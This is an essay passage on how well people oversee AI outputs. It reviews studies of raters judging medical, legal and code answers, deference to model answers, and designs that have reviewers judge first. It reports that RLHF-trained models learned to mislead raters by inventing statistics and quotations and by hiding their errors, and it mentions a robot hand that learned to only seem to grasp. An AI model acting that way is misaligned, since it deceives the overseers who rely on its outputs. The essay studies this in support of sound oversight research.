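Guidelines for labeling "hearsay" can be wrong. If the guidelines wrongly class Arthur's remark as hearsay, a lawyer who has never heard of the project can point out the mistake. When two raters disagree about the remark, at least one of them is wrong, and if most raters call it hearsay, most raters are wrong. Lawyers may disagree about harder cases, but they can still argue from rules that the project didn't write.

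A project's own guidelines, by contrast, set the meaning of "helpful" on a five-point scale. Suppose they give a 4 to an answer that solves the user's problem but leaves out a minor step. An outsider may think the scale is badly designed, but can't show that such an answer deserves a 3. If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines, which the writers can correct, or the guidelines don't cover the case, and the writers have to make a new decision. Rule-makers stipulated the meaning of "hearsay" too, as the Supreme Court did when it classified tomatoes for import tax. But a project rating legal answers has to get the courts' meaning right, whereas it can choose its own meaning for "helpful".

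People disagree about what counts as "harmful". A developer can define harm by 14 categories and get consistent labels, but critics can still say that the categories misrepresent harm, and no profession has the authority to settle the dispute. Raters may disagree because one was careless, or because they have different information or values.

Developers often treat all such disagreement as error. Fleisig (2026), in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, blames this partly on two meanings of "bias". A rater is biased in the statistical sense if her labels are far from the average, but this doesn't make her prejudiced. If she belongs to a community that a post attacks, she may know more about its context than the other raters, and the average itself may reflect prejudice. Fleisig built a model that predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a post, so that developers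 can flag posts on which the group and the majority are likely to differ. Its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a baseline.

Members of the targeted group are experts on only part of what judging a post "harmful" requires. A member may know that an innocent-looking phrase is an insult, and can correct a rater who took it literally. But two people who both know what the phrase means may still disagree about how offensive a post has to be before it counts as harmful. Fleisig also warns against treating a group as if all its members had one opinion. When people disagree, the developer has to decide whose judgment should count, and learning more about the phrase won't settle that.

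The same limit applies to the answer about fasting. A physician could tell the ten raters how dangerous a three-day fast is, and some might change their marks. But her medical knowledge doesn't determine how much risk an answer can leave out before it counts as harmful.

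## Studies of raters judging technical content without help

Many raters judge technical answers with no physician or lawyer to ask. To measure how well people do this, researchers give them answers already known to be right or wrong and compare how often they approve each kind.

### Lay readers of medical advice

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3, a model far behind today's, answer them too. They used four physicians' grades to sort GPT-3's answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). Ninety-six members of the public then judged ten answers each, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and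 81% of the doctors' answers.

These approvals carry very little information. Using them to filter GPT-3's answers would have raised the share of high-accuracy answers from 56% to about 58%.

The readers also felt they understood the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.5 and of the doctors' answers at 4.0. One question on the site was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who has never heard of the condition can follow both answers but has no way to choose between them.

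However, the 87% covers doubtful answers as well as false ones, because an answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or worse. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When three of the four also graded the doctors' answers, they gave the AI answers significantly lower marks. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect distrust of AI, in which case the lay readers were less mistaken than they appear.

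Lay readers did much better in Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026). The 115 participants read 15 pieces of chatbot advice about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in children. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate piece was accurate. For the five inaccurate pieces, an average of 23% agreed that the advice was accurate, with a range of 11% to 36%.

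The errors were probably easier to spot. Only 11% accepted the advice to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which a cautious reader can reject without medical training. The advice that 36% accepted attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, which sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know what else can cause those symptoms. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice without a clinician's review, so their labels are less reliable than Shekar's.

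The study also tested whether a confident tone makes people trust bad advice. People rated how confident each answer sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers written to sound confident averaged 4.9 and those written to sound tentative averaged 5.0, so people didn't notice the intended difference. Accuracy affected these ratings more, with accurate answers averaging 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0. Perhaps people hear confidence in advice they already believe. The study can't show that tone is harmless, because the researchers didn't write the same advice in both tones. People were more accepting of the two tentative wrong answers than of the three confident ones, but the two sets were about different illnesses.

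### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, had experts and laypeople rate the same answers on three scales, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. With 1 as perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 with each other, while pairs of laypeople reached only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a similar measure. Agreement between the average lay score and the average expert score was higher than between pairs of laypeople, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. A single lay rating is therefore mostly noise, but averaging several recovers part of the experts' judgment.

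*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to real questions about medication. Three evaluators with different levels of experience checked 70 chatbot answers for factual errors. The beginner found errors in 32 answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. If the expert was right, the advanced evaluator missed at least 16 faulty answers. All three preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, so a developer who collected only preferences would have seen near-perfect agreement and no sign that the evaluators disagreed about the facts.

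Lay raters may also score several qualities from one overall impression. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors scored model answers significantly higher for accuracy than for qualities such as completeness and practicality. Scores from the relatives of sick children did not differ significantly across these qualities. The relatives may not have judged accuracy separately, although their scores could also have varied too much for a difference to show.

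Developers often check an automated judge by comparing its scores with people's, and the choice of people affects the result. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 collections of human ratings. For ratings on a graded scale, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. In one example, an expert gave a clumsy German translation 59 out of 100, while models gave it 90 or more. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both respond to surface features.

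Newer models' ratings may be closer to those of experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two recent models scored summaries, and they agreed with experts far better than crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. They also agreed better with the experts than with the crowd. On fluency, both the models and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts, which is worse than chance. The study covered only summaries, but its results suggest that tuning a current model to match crowd ratings could make it a worse judge.

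### How far physicians agree

The largest published body of expert ratings of medical AI is part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. Physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. OpenAI had reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1, acting as grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

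These rates are less impressive than they look, because physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. Most cases had two graders, so that is roughly the right baseline for the physicians' 77.5% unanimity, which is only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict graders don't explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer could supply the missing context, but this would help only a little because missing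 context explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test in Chinese, reports that many of the answers physicians agreed on least were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or a limit on who can take a drug. One physician may read the missing condition into the answer because any competent colleague would, while another marks it as absent. A lay rater is unlikely to notice the omission.

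### Programmers judging code

Code is a good subject for such studies because researchers can run it to find out which outputs are wrong. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a required condition. Each programmer saw ten short programs, each with a model-written assertion, and said whether the assertion was correct.

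The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted slightly more than half of the errors. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The worst result involved a program that lists the items two lists have in common, each item once. The incorrect assertion failed to account for the removal of duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program correctly returns [1], but the assertion checks for [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it.

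Surprisingly, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted how well Kaufman's participants did. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a conflicting result from a small debugging experiment, in which expert programmers could often tell when a model's answer was wrong and novices were at serious risk of following it. The tasks were different, though. The debuggers were trying to make a program work, so they could see the consequences of a bad suggestion, whereas Kaufman's participants only had to read and decide.

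The table shows how often raters approved right and wrong outputs in the three studies that measured both. The last column divides the approval rate for right outputs by the rate for wrong ones, which is Goldman's measure of what an approval adds.

| Study | Raters and items | Approved when right | Approved when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Lay readers, medical answers | 95% | 87% | 1.1 |
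| Denecke and Gabarron | Lay readers, medical advice | 75% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Programmers, assertions | 74% | 51% | 1.4 |

The ratio depends as much on how well the errors are hidden as on who is looking for them, so a difference in ratios doesn't show that lay readers judge medicine better than programmers judge code. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that a rater's ratio on one project will hold on another.

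### Law and science

The evidence from law is thinner because it mostly measures either the models' errors or the readers' trust. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law and counted the wrong answers given with high confidence. These made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's. Meta AI often applied rules that Parliament had since amended. A reader without legal training would recognize such a rule as law and have no reason to suspect that it was out of date.

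Research on users suggests that many would accept it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed what people wrote on Reddit about using AI for real legal problems, and found that they relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and was reassuring. Other Reddit users sometimes caught the errors, so these people did have experts of a sort to consult. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court describe their cases in ways that make models more likely to err, and are also the least able to notice the errors. This is plausible, but none of the three works measures how often a lay reader accepts a wrong legal answer that a lawyer would reject.

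GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The participants were answering questions rather than approving a model's answers, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a clever rater can look up whatever she doesn't know, since she must understand how a source applies to the case before she can use it.

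Scientists often disagree when they rate AI-generated research. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. They agreed least on soundness, the quality that an approval is usually supposed to guarantee. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts which of two AI-written research reports was better. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. That figure is rough because it comes from only 50 judgments on ten pairs, but one scientist's preference between two such reports is clearly weak evidence of quality.

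### Training a model on approval: results from 2023 and 2024

Raters' mistakes taught the robotic hand to only seem to grasp an object, and they can teach a language model to mislead people too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers, which a model could learn to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on such judgments.

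The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task.

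For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model writing the programs for passing the two easiest tests.

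| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely improved. With the first reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

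The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the passages, they invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, and they stopped arguing for one option and then the other, a habit that had revealed the original model's errors. On the programs, they made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One faulty program passed all four tests a rater wrote for it, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only about 27% of the tests in the original collection.

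These were small models, and today's models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. It requires only a reward that some wrong answers can receive, and the lay ratings of medical answers would provide one.

### Experts who don't check everything

Even experts may approve answers without verifying them if their instructions allow it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Specialists wrote the questions, which then passed two rounds of human review. The reviewers were in a position similar to an overseer's, though they were judging other people's answers rather than a model's. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its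 accuracy.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers then checked a similar set of questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. By either estimate, a large share of the errors had passed people who were qualified to catch them.

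The makers kept only questions that leading models failed, which made a thorough review more important. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and that models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and practically all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees them. A reviewer who assumes that nearly all the questions are sound, as they were when submitted, will check too little.

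FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its audit. *HLE-Verified* (2026) went further by revising the exam and estimating how much the flaws had distorted models' scores. It also keeps disputed questions in a separate set for specialists to work on. That seems wiser than forcing a verdict on every question, because it records which questions lack the experts' approval.

### Finding the cause of a wrong approval

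Most of these studies count wrong approvals without showing whether the raters deferred, hurried, judged by style, or tried to check and failed. A few include controls that rule out at least one of these explanations.

Wen and colleagues addressed haste most directly. Their raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after it, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise in wrong approvals didn't come from reduced effort. Lack of time could still explain why the raters made so many mistakes even before that training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, well over 3,000 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. These raters knew what the words meant but had to rely on the model's account of a text they couldn't finish.

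The programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had no such limit. They took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an assertion and 123 seconds when they caught the error. Haste may have caused the mistakes, or programmers who suspected an error may have taken extra time to confirm it. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while they judged 50 assertions. They made 11 mistakes, seven of them in the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. They usually did some real checking in those seven cases too.

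Trust in the model probably doesn't explain the results of *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Ten marketing and sales professionals were asked to list the flaws in eight analyses of sales data, which a model had carried out in code and explained in plain language. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, without giving a rate. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8.

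The marketing professionals still did not find any of the flaws consistently. All of them missed that an analysis meant to maximize sales left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays. They knew about holidays but failed to apply that knowledge to a technical text. When Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps for a second group, eight of nine people noticed that the model had tested only one price from a range, compared with five of ten in the first group. Some people in the first group had apparently not seen that there was a decision to question. The groups are too small to show how common this is.

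To test whether people defer to a named source, Shekar and colleagues told another 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, choosing the label at random. The "doctor" label made people trust the high-accuracy AI answers more, but had no significant effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones. Respect for doctors therefore doesn't seem to explain why people accepted the low-accuracy answers, though they may still have deferred to whoever they imagined had written them.

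Style is the hardest cause to isolate, because fluent wording can also make a reader assume that the writer is an expert. Wen and colleagues came closest, with a control that rewarded models for correct answers instead of convincing ones. Wrong approvals rose far less in the control, so the increase came from rewarding convincing answers and not from reinforcement learning itself. But the models trained to be convincing changed both the style and the content of their arguments, which now included invented evidence. To separate style from deference, a study would have to keep a false claim the same and change its wording for some raters and its stated source for others. Hosking and colleagues varied the wording and Shekar and colleagues the source, but neither study varied both for the same answers.

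## Experiments in which reviewers see the model's answer first

A reviewer who sees a model's answer before giving her own, and adopts it every time, will be right exactly as often as the model. That accuracy is the deference baseline, and a reviewer who only matches it hasn't made the answers any more accurate. In what researchers call open consultancy, a model picks an answer and argues for it, and a person judges the answer. People deciding whether to believe a chatbot are in much the same position. In one influential experiment, people with a model's help easily beat the deference baseline, but they may have done so without scrutinizing the model.

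### Beating the model with the model's help

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers out of a model that often made mistakes. Five people answered 100 four-choice questions from MMLU, a collection taken largely from practice exams. Many of the questions require specialized knowledge. Five other people answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Participants could question the model however they liked and restart the conversation at any time. They also answered a separate set of questions without the model.

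| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These figures leave out two people, one from each group. They had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they didn't need the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

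Participants described some sensible ways of questioning the model, such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to see whether the answer changed. But they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and Bowman and colleagues didn't consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

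### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, longer conversations were less likely to end in a correct answer, the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examining the model explained the high scores. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

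The transcripts don't prove this, because people ask more about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often even if asking helped. But the simple strategy is enough to produce high scores, as an example shows.

Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the others. On her own, she scores 30% plus a quarter of the remaining 70%, or 47.5%. A model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and does equally well on those she knows and those she doesn't. If she gives her own answer when she knows it and copies the model otherwise, she scores 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. She beats the model by nine points and her unaided score by more than 30 without examining any of the model's arguments.

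More generally, if she knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m*, the pair scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. Bowman's participants scored 57.2% alone on the exam questions, which is what people would score if they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. With a model that is also right 57.2% of the time, the formula predicts 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck. If participants got the model to do as well as it did with the best prompting method, the formula predicts about 80%, which is more than they scored. We don't need to suppose in either case that they could tell when the model was wrong.

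On the story questions, the formula predicts 72.0% with the model asked directly, and participants scored 76.8%. They may have gained the extra points by checking the model's answers, since they could ask the model for a quotation and search for it in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

The strategy suits someone who just wants the right answer, but it is much less useful as a check on the model, and this problem is easier to overlook as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer scores 96.5%, which looks excellent. But of the model's five errors per hundred questions, she catches only the ones on questions she knows, an average of 1.5, and misses the other 3.5.

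Even this assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly. The table shows what happens if they aren't.

| Where the model's errors fall | Pair's score, model right 70% of the time | Pair's score, model right 95% of the time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all questions | 79% | 96.5% | 30% |
| Only on questions the reviewer doesn't know | 70% | 95% | None |
| Only on questions the reviewer knows | 100% | 100% | All |

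The second row is probably closer to the truth for technical work than the third, because what is hard for a person is often hard for a model too. In the earlier example of a model's 100 sentences about hearsay, one of the 60 sentences restating the rules was false, and nine of the 40 applying them to a case were. A rater who has memorized the rules but can't apply them could check 60 of the 100 sentences and would catch one of the ten errors.

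*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this overlap. It combined ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, and looked at cases where one person had disagreed with the AI. A second person, who judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer, was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. The AI couldn't have influenced these second judgments, so the cases it got wrong must have been harder for people as well.

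### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people can scrutinize a model when they know little about the subject. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first on their own and then after talking to a model. They scored 55% alone, and those who received no help beyond the conversation then scored 69%, significantly below the 75% that the model scored when asked directly. Someone who scores 55% on two-choice questions knows about 10% of the answers and guesses the rest, so these participants would have scored 77.5% if they had copied the model's answer whenever they didn't know.

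Some participants did catch the model's errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, examines 72 conversations in which people chose the right answer even though the model had earlier got the question wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. Those participants were really scrutinizing the model, but their methods only work if the model is inconsistent when it is wrong.

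The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions, of which the medical ones were about surgery. For each question, they first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a 2023 model far behind today's, and gave a new estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots, and gave a last estimate. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by the model.

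In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word. According to the model, one meant "cry" and the other "scream", which a reader could check by looking up the words. Questions about law and surgery were harder to check this way because participants had to apply what they read to a particular case.

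Reviewers who saw only the model's answer finished with 74% correct, and those who also had the list finished with 73%. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer, even though they did about 1,700 hours of research in total if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

On average, researching the model's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. In the second wave of the experiment, participants were paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer on nearly all the questions, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

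Explanations from three participants who each became more confident in a wrong answer show how this happened. One, researching a question about hearsay, decided the evidence was permissible because it "met the threshold of several exceptions", and added, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." A third, who had understood only parts of a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

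A reviewer who finds nothing against a claim can reasonably become more confident in it, but how much more depends on how likely her search was to uncover a mistake. If she is 75% sure of the model's answer before searching, and her search would reveal half of all wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, she should be about 86% sure after finding nothing. If it would reveal only one wrong answer in ten, she should be about 77% sure. Research on hearsay by someone without legal training is probably closer to the second case, since a web page that lists the exceptions won't contradict the claim that a particular statement meets one of them.

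A reviewer who weighs her searches correctly should still become less confident in wrong answers on average, because successful searches lower her confidence by more than fruitless ones raise it. Her average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 43% in the first case above, and to about 69% in the second. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. That explanation is plausible and fits what participants wrote. But the model gave only 12 wrong answers, so the sources people found on those questions may instead have happened to be misleading.

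Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, though their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people are better off without the model. But when a reviewer hasn't seen the model's answer, her agreement with it is stronger evidence that the answer is right. If she were right 73% of the time and her errors were unrelated to the model's, the two would agree on 61.5% of the questions, and about 89% of the answers they agreed on would be right, compared with 75% for a reviewer who copies the model. Real errors overlap, so the true advantage would be smaller.

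### Clinicians who accept wrong recommendations

Professionals might do better than Recchia's participants, who mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each patient, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

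They accepted 374 of the 748 incorrect recommendations, exactly half, and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. Half of the participants had a limit of 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding those responses raises the share of incorrect recommendations accepted to 52%. Participants often accepted incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than correct ones, by an average of about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. The study doesn't show how well they would have diagnosed the patients alone, and diagnosis isn't usually a nurse's job.

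Overall, these clinicians made the right decision 66% of the time, far above the deference baseline of 48%, which was low because the AI was wrong so often. If they had accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as they did here, but from an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have made the right decision about 82% of the time. That is 13 points below the baseline, even though their ability to tell good advice from bad would be the same. The deference baseline therefore goes from easy to very hard to beat as the model improves.

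### Judging before seeing the answer

If the model's answer influences what a reviewer looks for and how she interprets what she finds, one remedy is to have her judge the case before seeing the answer. Recchia's participants recorded an initial estimate, but for most of them it was little better than a guess, and they did their research only after reading the model's answer. Judging first should help more when the reviewer is skilled enough to reach a good verdict on her own.

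Several earlier findings support having reviewers work on a problem before they see the model's answer. One of Bowman's participants, who asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for its answer, wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which people working with an AI did worse if it presented its answer and reasons before they had tried the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. People also tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it.

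Reviewers need not take longer if they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found that requiring a provisional decision added no time to the reading of medical images, although those who decided first considered the AI's advice less useful. The provisional decision also supplies the initial verdict needed for measures of reliance such as those in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

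*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a less encouraging trial, in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten. In the last block, they also showed a visual display of each heartbeat that came from a different recording than the sound, as a further hint that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others listened and gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

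Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so 48% of the final verdicts from those who judged first agreed with the AI's wrong verdict. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does count against the idea that judging first reliably protects people from a failing system.

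Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer showed no significant drop in the accuracy of their first verdicts across the four blocks, so lack of skill doesn't explain the decline. From the second block on, participants would have done better to ignore the AI. Yet only six of the 48 reported afterward that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether it had changed.

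Their behavior makes more sense given what they had been told about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, then whenever they disagree, the AI is eight times as likely to be right as she is (0.96 × 0.25 against 0.04 × 0.75), so she should defer to it. But she should become suspicious if they disagree too often. She would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of the recordings, or roughly three in a block of ten, compared with seven or eight in ten for an AI that is always wrong.

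Participants' confidence in their own first verdicts fell over the course of the experiment, apparently because of these disagreements, even though the verdicts did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

A hospital could avoid this mistake by having a program compare the physicians' first verdicts with the AI's and raise an alarm when disagreements become unusually common. Judging first would then be useful even if it never changed a physician's final decision. The alarm would work best for sudden failures like the one in the trial. An AI that had always made the same small share of errors would produce a steady rate of disagreement, which would not set off the alarm.

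People don't always give way so easily. In Berger's datasets, people who had judged correctly kept their verdict 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they gave way only 34% of the time. Participants in the heart-sound trial may have been more willing to give way because the AI was advertised as 96% accurate, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

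Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the AI's verdict. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's verdict. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

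When the AI was wrong, however, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice, because the second person so often made the same mistake as the AI. The method was more accurate overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases it gained about ten points. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the second role, which should help with errors that the first person notices. But if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case never reaches the second.

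## Experiments on helping reviewers with evidence, critiques and debate

A developer can choose which of an AI's answers people review, and which parts of the AI's work they see with those answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both choices in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had warned that a rater might always defer to the AI if its answer came with a persuasive explanation, which would make asking her pointless.

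### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

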